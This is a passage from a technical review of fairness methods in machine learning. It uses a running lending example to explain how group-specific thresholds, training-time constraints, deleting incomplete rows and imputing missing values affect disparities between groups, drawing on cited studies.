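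Post-processing fails here because it starts with yes-or-no decisions. If the model had output the probabilities in the table, the lender could have set a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 15% for group 0, and accepted exactly the people with savings. The example therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it matters to a lender whose vendor supplies only decisions.

Information can also disappear in training. Woodworth and colleagues show that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, leads to the same useless classifier. Restricting the type of model has the same effect, even with the squared loss, which would otherwise produce accurate probabilities. A linear model limited to one feature uses group membership, because group predicts repayment better than savings do. A short credit scorecard could have a milder version of this problem.

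The example is extreme, with base rates of 90% and 10%. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. Their winning models were flexible and produced scores, which avoided both causes of the failure.

### Small groups

Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many cases are enough to distinguish a classifier with no equalised-odds gap from one with a gap of at least α, with a probability of error below δ:

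n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × smallest cell)

The smallest cell is the share of people in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the loan pool from the first section, that combination is group 0's defaulters, at 18%. Detecting a 10-point gap with 95% confidence would take about 57,000 people, or about a million if the smallest cell were 1%. These figures are cautious guarantees, and a real audit would usually need far fewer people. Halving the smallest cell still doubles the requirement, and halving the gap quadruples it.

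This affects fairness constraints as well as thresholds, since both rely on error rates estimated from the same cells. Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the two by training on half of the data under an approximate constraint, then using the other half to correct the remaining gap. They prove that, in general, no procedure can beat this one by more than a constant factor, and that a constraint on the training data alone can do worse. But finding the best classifier under the constraint is computationally intractable, so they also propose a looser constraint on correlations that is practical for linear models.

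Having few examples also makes the scores themselves less accurate. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) compares a training-time method with a post-processing method based on the same theory. The training-time method often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its advantage was larger on COMPAS, the smaller of the two datasets, plausibly because of poor probability estimates.

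Thresholds can also overfit the cases used to set them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, thresholds chosen on the training data widened the gap in the school-performance test, which had only 395 pupils. On the medical survey, by far the smallest dataset Cruz and Hardt used, thresholds still did as well as the alternatives, but the margins of error were wide enough to hide a real difference.

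### When the lender cannot use the group

The case for thresholds assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group and is allowed to use it. A lender that can use only the score must treat everyone with the same score alike, so it cannot set a separate threshold for each group.

It can do better if it still has the features. As in the section on fairness penalties, the cut-off can then depend on how likely someone with those features is to belong to group 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove that the best rule has this general form for any number of groups and outcomes. For demographic parity, it starts with the probability of each outcome and adds

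Σ λₐ × (1 − P(A = a | X) / P(A = a))

The sum has one term for each group a. That term depends on whether the applicant's features are more or less common in the group than in the population, and λₐ sets the size of the correction. The rule then picks the outcome with the highest total.

A lender can apply such a rule without retraining its repayment model, but it needs a second model to estimate each applicant's probability of belonging to each group. For equalised odds, that second model must also account for the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the final error grows with the errors of both models. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats a known group as the special case in which the group probability is always 0 or 1.

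The mathematical argument therefore still holds when the group is unavailable, but it requires accurate estimates of both group membership and repayment. The concern about disparate treatment discussed in the section on fairness penalties also applies here.

### Images, text and predictions of amounts

There is less evidence on images and text, where a model has to extract useful features from raw data. If a model ranks people badly within one group, the lender will struggle to identify who in that group will repay, wherever it sets the thresholds.

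*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) gives some theoretical support for adjusting an accurate model's predictions in regression, which predicts an amount such as income. Demographic parity here means the predictions have the same distribution in every group. The best way to achieve it keeps each person's rank within their group and moves the groups' predictions to a common distribution. For example, if the 70th percentile of predicted income is $50,000 in one group and $40,000 in another, and the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, everyone at their group's 70th percentile gets a prediction of $46,000.

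Fukuchi trains an ordinary regression model on half of the data and uses the other half to estimate these adjustments. Both steps contribute to the error. Fukuchi proves that when the ordinary prediction problem is harder than estimating the adjustments, no method that achieves parity as the data grows can reduce its worst-case error at a faster rate than this one. The prediction problem is often harder with images, text and audio, because the model has to learn from many variables at once, while each group's adjustment depends only on the prediction, which is a single number.

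The result does not guarantee that post-processing is best on any particular dataset. It concerns how fast the worst-case error shrinks, so another method could still be better by a constant factor. It also assumes that the ordinary model is as good as possible in this worst-case sense, that each person's group is known when the decision is made, and that the adjustments are reasonably smooth.

Zhang and colleagues included the CelebA photographs in their experiments. But they compared methods only within each family, so their results do not show whether training-time methods or post-processing works better on images.

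### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Where to Intervene?* tests the three families under difficult conditions, using training data protected by differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that no one person's record has much influence on the result. The researchers generated artificial training data this way from four datasets, at 12 levels of privacy, and trained three types of model. They applied eight fairness methods, repeated each experiment 20 times, and measured the results on the original test data.

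To compare the families, they combined predictive performance and disparity into one score, where lower is better:

√(½ × (1 − performance)² + ½ × gap²)

Performance was either accuracy or the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. The gap was either in acceptance rates or in true positive rates. The best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of paired comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79.2%. Its average advantages were 0.020 and 0.029, respectively. For a model with 80% accuracy, an improvement of 0.02 is equivalent to cutting a 20-point gap to about 16 points.

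Post-processing had an advantage in this experiment because it used real records to set its adjustments, while the other methods learned only from artificial ones. The same two post-processing methods still gave the best trade-offs when they used privacy-protected records for this step instead. Tuning the in-processing methods did not change the overall ranking either. But the combined score left out the gap in accuracy between groups, which the fairness methods as a whole widened by two points on average.

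The noise makes the models' scores less accurate, so the near-optimality theorem guarantees little here. Adjusting thresholds probably did well because the noise affected the other methods even more. As *Where to Intervene?* points out, those methods have to learn their corrections from the distorted data.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies fairness techniques designed for training to the predictions of a finished model. The results almost exactly matched those of the original training-time methods. This suggests that much of what a fairness penalty achieves does not require retraining the model, though the adjustment can be more complex than setting a threshold for each group.

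Combining the two approaches seems to add little. Zhang and colleagues trained models under an equalised-odds constraint until the gap fell below a set level, between 10 and 20 points, then switched to post-processing. They tested this on only two datasets, both tabular, from the US census and a Brazilian school examination. The combination did slightly better in some cases, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. This would be expected if both methods approximate the same optimal rule, as Zhang and colleagues' theory implies.

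The evidence supports adjusting thresholds first when the data is tabular and plentiful, the model produces good scores, and the lender is allowed to use group membership. The case for changing how the model is trained is stronger when groups are small or the model is restricted.

### What each family needs

In practice, a lack of access to the training process or to group labels may rule out a method before its accuracy matters. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes the need for group labels at decision time as a serious practical limit on many post-processing methods.

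| Method | Access to training | Group labels for past cases | Group labels at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Group-specific thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-offs based on estimated group membership | No, but requires a second model | Yes | No |

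## What it means to assume that the training data is complete

Most fairness methods require a complete training set, as Jeong, Wang and Calmon note in *Fairness without Imputation*. Papers often leave this requirement unstated, but *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which proposes a way to trade off fairness criteria, explicitly assumes that the recorded outcomes are representative and not systematically censored. It also says that many fairness criteria depend on the same assumption.

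Training data is complete if every feature value is present, every outcome is observed, every group label is recorded, and the rows represent the people the model will be used on. Each condition can fail separately. A lender with a full file on every borrower meets the first three, but if it used to refuse most young applicants, its borrowers do not represent the people who will apply next year. If only the group labels are missing, combining separate datasets may still make it possible to bound the size of a disparity, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does.

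A missing value is different from a variable that nobody measured. A lender can see when an applicant leaves the income box empty, but if the form never asked about savings, the dataset looks complete. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) calls such a variable "unobserved".

Missing records are also a different problem from a small group. If group 1 supplies 40 of 1,000 applicants because few of its members live nearby, the estimates for it are imprecise, but more data would improve them. If it supplies 40 because the lender lost the files of those who repaid early, the estimates are skewed, and more data collected in the same way would make them more precise without correcting the skew.

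### Three reasons for a blank

Statisticians classify missing values by what determines whether a value is missing. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, use the three standard categories, which a loan application can illustrate:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): blanks are unrelated to any of the data. A scanner fault wipes the income from one form in ten, whoever filled it in.
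- Missing at random (MAR): blanks depend only on values that the lender has. Self-employed applicants leave their income blank more often, but the form records who is self-employed. Among self-employed people who are otherwise alike on paper, those who leave it blank earn as much as those who do not.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): blanks depend on the missing values themselves. People with low incomes leave the box empty because they expect a refusal.

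The category depends on which other columns the lender keeps. If self-employed people had different incomes from employees, deleting the employment column would change the MAR example to MNAR.

A lender can test for MCAR by checking whether people with and without blanks differ in their other recorded values. In *Missing the missing values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and rejected MCAR for all six. Passing the test would not prove MCAR, because the test cannot examine the missing values.

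For the same reason, no test on the data alone can generally tell MAR from MNAR. Suppose 90 applicants are identical on every other recorded feature. Sixty give their income, which is high for 40 of them and low for 20, and 30 leave it blank. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | High incomes | Low incomes | Who leaves the box blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | 60 | 30 | A third of each |
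| MNAR | 40 | 50 | 60% of low earners, no high earners |

Both explanations produce identical records, and would do so even with 90 million applicants. Yet low earners make up a third of the applicants under one and more than half under the other. The lender would need outside information to choose between them, such as payslips from a random sample of the people who left the box blank.

### What deleting incomplete rows does to each method

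The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete every row that has one, which is called complete-case analysis. How this affects a fairness method depends on which quantities the method estimates.

Suppose half of the 200 repayers in group 1 lack an income figure, perhaps because their branch asked for proof of income only when borrowers fell behind. Deleting their rows leaves 900 people, of whom 300 belong to group 1 and 520 repaid. Reweighing uses only the number of people in each combination of group and outcome. If group and outcome were independent, there would be 300 × 520/900 = 173 repayers from group 1. Only 100 remain, so the weight of each rises from 1.24 to 1.73.

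This larger weight partly makes up for the deletion. Deleting a random half of the repayers in group 1 halves that group's apparent odds of repayment. Without weights, an accurate model that uses the group as an input would then accept people in group 1 only if their real probability of repaying is above 67%, instead of 50%. With the new weights, the cut-off is 42% for group 1 and 63% for group 0. Reweighing the full data would have given 38% and 59%, so even with reweighing, deletion raises the cut-off for both groups.

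The result is different if the deleted repayers are unlike the others. The loan classifier from the first section accepts 120 of group 1's repayers and refuses 80. Suppose people with irregular earnings tend both to lack proof of income and to get low scores, so that deletion removes 60 of the refused repayers and 40 of the accepted ones. All future applicants will have to state their income, so the classifier will judge people like those in the full pool. The lender would measure these gaps between the groups:

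| | Full pool | Random half of repayers deleted | Mostly refused repayers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of group 1's repayers | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 22 points | 29 points | 22 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Gap in error rates | 10 points | 7 points | 0 points |

The weight is the same in the last two columns because reweighing does not account for who is missing within each combination of group and outcome. In the last column, it makes the remaining repayers stand in for people with quite different finances.

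Fairness penalties and constraints use averages over the training sample. With a random half of the repayers missing, a demographic parity penalty measures a gap of 29 points when the real gap is 22. A model that reached parity on the remaining rows would accept a larger share of group 1 than of group 0 in practice, because group 1 has more repayers than appear in the data.

Group-specific thresholds depend on the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. In the last column, the classifier already seems to satisfy equal opportunity, so the lender would not change its thresholds and the real gap of 20 points would remain. The acceptance gap in that column is unchanged only by coincidence.

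According to Goel and colleagues, a true or false positive rate measured on incomplete data is correct only if, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the model's decision is unrelated to whether their row is present. They also trained models with several fairness methods on versions of Adult and COMPAS with rows missing. On Adult, reweighing left an acceptance gap of 7 points in the training data but 24 points in the test data. On COMPAS, the gaps were 12 and 23 points.

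### When complete-case analysis is safe

Under MCAR, the complete rows are a random sample of all rows, so deletion costs precision but does not skew the results. Otherwise, some estimates can remain correct while others do not, depending on what determines whether a row is complete:

| What determines whether a row is complete | Probability of repaying, given features and group | Acceptance rates | True and false positive rates |
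|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Group and outcome | Skewed | Skewed | Correct |
| Features and group | Correct | Skewed | Skewed |
| Features and outcome | Skewed | Skewed | Skewed |

An estimate is "correct" if it approaches the true value as the data grows, and "skewed" if it generally does not. Goel and colleagues prove the third row's results on repayment probabilities for data in which past decisions, based only on recorded features and group, determined which people have rows. The same reasoning applies to deletion.

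The third row also covers some MNAR data. If people leave their income blank because it is low, whether a row is complete depends on a feature. A flexible model trained on the complete rows can still learn how likely someone with a given income is to repay, if enough low earners reported their income. But the lender cannot use those rows to measure how often the model accepts each group, because low earners are underrepresented in them. The lender needs a more representative sample to set thresholds or check for a gap between groups.

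Deleting incomplete rows can also remove much of the data. If each of 10 features is blank for 5% of people, independently of the others, only 60% of rows are complete. With 30 features, only 21% are complete. If each feature is blank for 10% of people in group 1 and 5% in group 0, then with 10 features the loan pool shrinks from 600 to about 359 people in group 0 and from 400 to about 139 in group 1. Every estimate for group 1 becomes much less precise, even if the blanks within each group are completely random.

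Finally, deletion does not help with new applicants who leave a box blank. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that researchers should test a model on everyone, including people with missing values, because otherwise someone else would have to decide those cases. The usual way to make predictions for them is to fill in the blanks, but Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, warn that this can make discrimination worse.

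### What fairness toolkits do

Many developers use fairness methods through free software libraries, so a library's default settings can decide what happens to incomplete rows. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, reviewed four of them:

| Toolkit | Treatment of missing values in 2019 |
|---|---|
| AIF360 | Deleted the rows |
| Fairness-Comparison | Deleted the rows |
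| Themis-ML | Deleted the columns |
| Aequitas | Assumed that the user had already removed them |

Deleting a column keeps every person but discards a feature for everyone, including those who supplied it.

AIF360 still deletes incomplete rows when it prepares a dataset in the standard way, though developers can supply their own function to handle missing values first. A newer part of the toolkit, designed to work like the machine learning library scikit-learn, also deletes these rows by default but has an option to turn this off. In the Adult dataset, deletion removes 3,620 of 48,842 people, or 7.4%. Most of the missing values are in the columns for occupation and type of employer.

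Fairlearn leaves more to the developer. Its *Mitigations* page describes its reductions methods as wrappers around an ordinary model, so what happens to missing values depends partly on whether that model accepts them. Many models do not. By default, scikit-learn's input check, *sklearn.utils.check_X_y*, rejects missing values in both features and outcomes. Developers should test their own combination of toolkit and model before relying on it. An error message at least reveals the problem, whereas automatic deletion is easy to overlook.

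Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 GitHub projects that used 13 such libraries. They found that users generally lacked the expertise to apply the libraries effectively and check the results, so many probably keep the default settings. The research literature may not alert them to the problem either. Caton, Malisetty and Haas, in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, observe that the field's reference datasets do not reflect the missing values common in real applications.

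### Are incomplete rows fairer?

In their 2019 review, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found that outcomes differed less between groups among people with missing values than among people with complete rows. This was true in all six of their comparisons, which covered two group attributes in each of three datasets. In 2021, they extended the analysis to six datasets and found the same pattern in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the Adult dataset, the share of people earning more than $50,000 differed between men and women by 19.9 percentage points in complete rows and 11.2 points in incomplete ones.

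They report an average gap of 19 points for complete rows and 10 points for incomplete ones. But this average keeps the signs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. In a credit-card dataset with only 27 incomplete rows, the gap favoured white applicants by 19 points in the complete rows and non-white applicants by 35 points in the incomplete ones. If the signs are ignored, the average gap in incomplete rows is 16 points, so the difference from complete rows is much smaller than it first appears.

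"Fairer" here means that the gap between groups is smaller in the recorded outcomes, not in a model's errors. This gap may be smaller simply because few people in either group had the favourable outcome. If only 10% of men with missing values earned more than $50,000, women could trail them by at most 10 percentage points.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then trained decision trees that can handle blanks directly, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data:

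| Training rows | Average acceptance gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 20 points | 77% |
| Complete rows only | 20 points | 77% |
| Incomplete rows only | 11 points | 67% |
| Complete rows, reduced to the number of incomplete ones | 16 points | 71% |

Training on incomplete rows alone gave the smallest gap but the least accurate trees. Part of the reduction seems to have come from having less data, since cutting the number of complete rows also narrowed the gap (last row of the table). Keeping the incomplete rows with the complete ones made almost no difference on average, probably because there were so few of them. The study gives good reason to check what deletion removes, but it doesn't give much reason to expect that keeping incomplete rows will noticeably reduce a model's disparities.

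### How far off can a complete-case estimate be?

Zhang and Long derive limits on the error that deletion causes when someone measures a disparity. They study the gap in average error between two groups. The true gap is the one a given model would have if no values were missing, and the estimate comes from complete rows, which can carry weights. With high probability,

|true gap − estimated gap| ≤ T₀ + T₁ + S₀ + S₁

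T₀ and T₁ measure how much the weighted complete rows in each group differ from the whole group. Each is a total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. S₀ and S₁ allow for sampling error and shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of complete rows in each group, but more data does not reduce T₀ or T₁.

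In the loan example with a random half of group 1's repayers deleted, T₀ is zero because group 0 is intact. T₁ is 17 points because repayers make up 50% of group 1 but only 33% of its complete rows. The actual error is about 3 points, since the measured gap in error rates falls from 10 points to 7. The bound is loose here because it must cover every pattern of mistakes a model could make. If the deleted repayers are mostly ones who were refused, the error is 10 points.

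Weights can bring T down to zero. The right weight for a row is proportional to 1 divided by the probability that such a row is complete. If a random half of group 1's repayers are missing, each remaining one should count twice. If mostly refused repayers are missing, those whom the model accepts should count 1.5 times and those whom it refuses should count 4 times. The lender therefore has to know what makes a row incomplete, which it can estimate from the data under MAR but only with further assumptions under MNAR.

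Even perfect weights leave some sampling error. Zhang and Long prove that, under certain conditions, the error has at least a 0.5% chance of exceeding

(1/24) × √(σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of complete rows in the groups, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the weighted errors. The proven probability is tiny, but in their simulations the error exceeded this level about 95% of the time. The smaller group usually contributes most to it, so adding people from the larger group does little to help.

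The upper bound may be too loose to show whether a disparity exists. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, the true gap was about 13 points, but the bound showed only that it was between 0 and 25.

Zhang and Long also deleted values of one feature and of the outcome from COMPAS, then compared the estimated gap between men and women with the gap on separate, complete data. The table shows the average error over 100 repetitions, in percentage points.

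| How they weighted complete rows | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| With the true probabilities | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| With probabilities from a logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| With probabilities from a support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Under MAR, logistic regression did almost as well as the true probabilities, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used a logistic formula to delete the values. Under MNAR, it barely improved on equal weights. Bad weights can be far worse than no weights, as they were with the support vector machine.

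MNAR is not always this harmful. In a second test, on gene-expression data from 649 people in an Alzheimer's study, equal weights gave the same average error under MAR and MNAR.

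## How filling in missing values changes group disparities

A lender can use imputation, which replaces each missing value with an estimate, instead of deleting incomplete rows. Developers typically impute first and then apply a fairness method to the completed table, an approach called impute-then-classify.

### Common imputation methods

- Mean imputation replaces a blank with the average of the recorded values in that column. For categories, the equivalent is the most frequent one, called the mode.
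- Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the k people who are most similar on the recorded features and uses their average or most common value.
- Iterative imputation predicts each incomplete column from the others, and goes through the columns repeatedly to refine the estimates. The predictions can come from a linear regression or, in a method called missForest, from a random forest.
- Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each blank, which gives several completed datasets. An analyst repeats the analysis on each one and combines the results.

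Multiple imputation is standard for estimating quantities such as average income, because the spread of the results across the completed datasets shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is less practical for prediction. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) explain in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* that a lender may have to train a model on each completed dataset, then fill in every new applicant's missing values several times and average the predictions. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) add in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* that there is no established way to combine fairness measures across the datasets.

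With single imputation, the lender fits the fill-in rule on the training data and applies the same rule to new applicants. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) criticise some research benchmarks for fitting the rule on training and test data together, which leaks information, and others for fitting a separate rule on each.

### Three risks for groups

Jeong and colleagues derive three ways imputation can lead to a disparity. To illustrate them, suppose average income in the loan pool is $50,000 in group 0 and $40,000 in group 1, with the same spread. Suppose also that 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 leave the income box blank, at random within each group.

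Imputation can be less accurate for one group than for the other. If the lender has no other features to go on and fills every blank with the one value that minimises the average squared error, the groups' errors differ by

|(q₁ − q₀) × (μ₁ − μ₀)² + σ₀² − σ₁²|

Here q is a group's share of all the blanks, and μ and σ² are the average and variance of the feature within the group. In the example, group 0 has 60 blanks and group 1 has 120, so the best single value is about $43,300. That is $6,700 below group 0's average and $3,300 above group 1's, so group 0 has the larger errors.

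Ordinary mean imputation gives the opposite result. It replaces each missing income with the average of the 540 recorded incomes in group 0 and the 280 in group 1, about $46,600. On average, this is $3,400 too low for group 0 and $6,600 too high for group 1. The more often a group leaves the box blank, the less it contributes to the average used to fill in its missing incomes. The formula applies to mean imputation only when both groups leave the box blank equally often.

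Using a separate average for each group would fix this, but the lender would need to know each new applicant's group and be allowed to use it. Separate averages also don't help if incomes vary more in one group, because a single value fits that group's members less well. Larger errors don't always disadvantage a group. Here they make applicants from group 1 look richer than they are, so the lender accepts more of them, including some who will default.

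A second risk is that the lender fills in blanks differently in training and in use. Jeong and colleagues prove that, if blanks occur by chance within each group,

gap in use ≤ gap in training + K × (p₀ × D₀ + p₁ × D₁)

where K is the largest possible loss for one person and p is the share of a group with a blank. D is the total variation distance, for people with blanks, between the completed data in training and in use.

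Suppose the classifier accepts anyone whose income is above $45,000. When every income is known, it accepts 62% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. When blanks are filled in as $46,600, it accepts everyone who left their income blank, and the rates become 66% and 58%. If a branch doesn't know that figure and uses its own customers' average of $41,000 instead, the classifier refuses everyone who left their income blank, and the rates become 56% and 28%. The acceptance gap grows from 8 to 28 points without any change to the model. The bound allows an increase of up to 40 points.

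Such mismatches can easily happen when a lender buys its model. The vendor may leave out the details of the imputation, or withhold them because an average can reveal private information about the people in the training data.

The third risk arises when developers impute the data before they know what model will use it. Jeong and colleagues call an imputation suitable for a type of model if some model of that type can achieve a low error and a small gap on the imputed data. They prove that, for some data, two types of model have no suitable imputation in common. However, one of the two types in their proof ignores the imputed feature, so no imputation could suit it, and the result is less informative than it sounds.

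A more convincing example is a dataset in which everyone in group 0 repays, everyone in group 1 defaults, one feature is blank for everybody, and another reveals the group. If a model can only accept people with high values of the blank feature, it predicts repayment correctly only when the fill-ins are high for group 0 and low for group 1. If it can only accept people with low values, the fill-ins must be the other way round.

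### When imputation erases a signal

A blank can itself predict the outcome. People who drink heavily, for instance, may be more likely to skip a question about alcohol. Feng and colleagues prove that imputation can destroy this information. Their Theorem 1 concerns a single feature with a limited set of possible values, such as a yes-or-no answer, and a classifier that must keep its equalised-odds gap below some limit. For any such limit and any share a below one third, there is a population in which

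best accuracy after imputation ≤ best accuracy with blanks kept − a

This holds for every imputation method, every type of classifier and any amount of data. The blanks in this population are as informative about the outcome as they could be, because their mutual information with it, −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a), equals the outcome's entropy.

For a = 10%, the population could be these 1,000 people:

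| Answer | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 100 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 450 |
| No | 0 | 450 |

A classifier that accepts exactly the people who left the question blank is 100% accurate. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds.

Now suppose the developer fills in every blank with "yes". The 100 people with Y = 1 become indistinguishable from the 450 who really answered yes. If a classifier accepts a share u of the people with a "yes" and a share v of those with a "no", the number of correct decisions is

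100u + 450(1 − u) + 450(1 − v) = 900 − 350u − 450v

The best it can do is accept nobody, which is right 900 times out of 1,000. Filling in "no" gives the same result by symmetry. Filling in random answers doesn't help either, because people with Y = 1 are still outnumbered in both categories.

The limit of one third comes from the coefficient of u. For a general share a of blanks, accuracy is

(1 − a) − ½(1 − 3a)u − ½(1 − a)v

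When a is below one third, 1 − 3a is positive and accepting people with a "yes" lowers accuracy, so the best classifier accepts nobody and loses exactly a. When a is above one third, the filled-in "yes" answers outnumber the genuine ones, and accepting everyone with a "yes" is best. With 500 blanks and 250 of each answer, this classifier is right 750 times out of 1,000. Imputation then lowers accuracy by 25 points, compared with 50 if the classifier accepted nobody.

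In this example, imputation doesn't create a gap between groups, because the resulting classifier accepts nobody. Its true positive rate is 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Accuracy would fall by the same amount without the limit on the gap. The harm can still be very unequal. If 80 of the 100 people with Y = 1 belong to group 1, that group loses 80 acceptances and the other loses 20, but an equalised-odds audit wouldn't detect this difference.

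### Why almost any imputation can also be optimal

In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove a seemingly opposite result. For almost every smooth rule for filling in blanks, a sufficiently flexible learner trained on the completed data approaches the best possible predictions as the data grows. This holds regardless of how many features have missing values or why they are missing, even if the data are MNAR. They state the theorem for regression and explain that it extends to yes-or-no outcomes. An earlier paper, *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019), had proved a similar result under narrower conditions.

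The proof relies on the learner's ability to distinguish filled-in values from observed ones. Each person can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. If there are three features and one is filled in from the other two, the completed points all lie on a surface, and points with no missing values almost never land exactly on it. A flexible learner can therefore treat points on the surface differently, which amounts to having a separate rule for people missing that value.

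The same thing can happen in the example of 1,000 people if the missing answer is an income instead of a yes or no. The developer fills in the 100 blanks with the average, say $46,585.37. Nobody else has exactly that income, so a decision tree can isolate it with two splits and accept only those 100 people. The tree is then 100% accurate, even though the developer filled in the missing values.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Le Morvan and colleagues assume that features vary continuously, while Feng and colleagues assume that features take a limited set of values and that imputation must choose one of them. Bertsimas and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for categorical features. Filling in the most frequent category can fall short of the best predictions even with unlimited data, but treating "missing" as its own category does not. They argue that, for prediction,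 filled-in values should be as easy as possible to tell apart from observed ones.

The type of feature is only a rough guide, though, because what matters is whether a filled-in row can be distinguished from one that had no missing values. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest $1,000, many people have a recorded income of $47,000, so a filled-in $47,000 does not stand out. A random draw from plausible incomes also hides that the value was missing, and the theorem does not cover random draws. But a filled-in category can be recognizable if it produces an impossible combination, such as a first-time borrower with three previous loans.

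The choice of model also matters, because a logistic regression cannot treat one particular income as an exception. Even flexible models may need a great deal of data to learn such exceptions, and Le Morvan and colleagues show that filling in the best estimate of each missing value usually leaves a prediction rule with sudden jumps. In their simulations, with 50 continuous features, half of the values missing and 100,000 training examples, they also tested cases where whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. Adding inputs that marked the filled-in values then markedly improved a neural network's predictions after mean or iterative imputation, so the network had evidently not learned to identify those values without the markers.

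Le Morvan and Varoquaux found a similar benefit on 19 datasets with numerical features, after deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. More accurate imputation barely improved XGBoost, a gradient boosting method and the strongest model they tested. Neither study compared groups, but a small group with few blanks gives a model fewer examples from which to learn what a blank means.

In *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) train the imputer and the classifier together. They report better accuracy than impute-then-classify on images and tabular data, but do not report results by group. In their proof that the method can be optimal, the ideal imputer makes completed rows look just like rows that were never incomplete. This is safe under MCAR, which the proof assumes, because blanks then carry no information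 about the outcome, but it would hide the only useful signal for the 1,000 people above.

### Smaller gaps from worse predictions

Caton and colleagues ran the largest early experiment on imputation and fairness. They deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns of the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets, then tried nine imputation methods and three types of classifier. They repeated each combination 100 times, which produced 208,800 results. The choice of imputation method had a statistically significant effect on every measure of fairness and performance, and the effect depended on the classifier. But with so many results, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

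With most methods of filling in missing numerical values, the combined gap in true and false positive rates between men and women was closer to zero than with complete data. Yet Caton and colleagues conclude that filling in missing values reduced fairness in all cases. Their overall fairness rankings, which combine five measures, support that conclusion. Caton and colleagues also pooled the three datasets, and Bhatti and colleagues object that this could hide differences between the datasets.

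Predictive performance also fell. Among 33 combinations of classifier and data treatment, random forests had an average performance rank of 1.4 with complete data and between 7.8 and 9.5 after numerical imputation. For logistic regression, the rank worsened from 2.3 to between 10.8 and 13.7. The ranks don't measure the size of the losses, but they suggest that a gap might shrink partly because crude imputation makes people look more alike, which leaves the model less information to tell them apart.

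In the loan example, suppose half of each group leaves the income box blank at random, and the classifier's decision depends only on whether income is above a cut-off. Everyone who leaves the box blank gets the same filled-in income, and therefore the same decision.

| | All incomes known | Filled in above the cut-off | Filled in below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates, group 0 and group 1 | 80%, 60% | 90%, 80% | 40%, 30% |
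| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 22 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Total error | 24% | 31% | 43% |

Both gaps halve, whichever value the lender fills in. If a share b of each group has a blank, both gaps shrink to (1 − b) times their original size. But the classifier is no better at recognising good borrowers in group 1. In the last column, it rejects half of the repayers it used to accept in each group, which is levelling down. In the middle column, more repayers get loans in both groups, but so do 152 more people who will default.

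The shrinkage also depends on both groups having the same rate of blanks. In the earlier example, where 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 left the box blank, the acceptance gap was 8 points when the filled-in value was above the cut-off and 28 points when it was below.

### Comparisons under different types of missingness

Bhatti and colleagues tested simpler methods with far more missing data. They used the same three datasets but chose features that strongly predict the outcome, such as capital gains in Adult and age in COMPAS. They set the missingness rate at 50% and created separate MCAR, MAR and MNAR versions of the data. In the MAR version, the disadvantaged group had more blanks. They either deleted the incomplete rows or filled in the blanks using the mode, a regression or nearest neighbours, and trained four types of classifier. None of the classifiers used the group attribute as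 an input.

Deletion most often gave the smallest gaps between groups, while mode or nearest-neighbour imputation gave the largest. Random forests generally had smaller gaps than logistic regression. Smaller gaps did not consistently come with lower accuracy. On the Adult dataset, nearest-neighbour imputation followed by logistic regression had both the largest gaps and the lowest accuracy.

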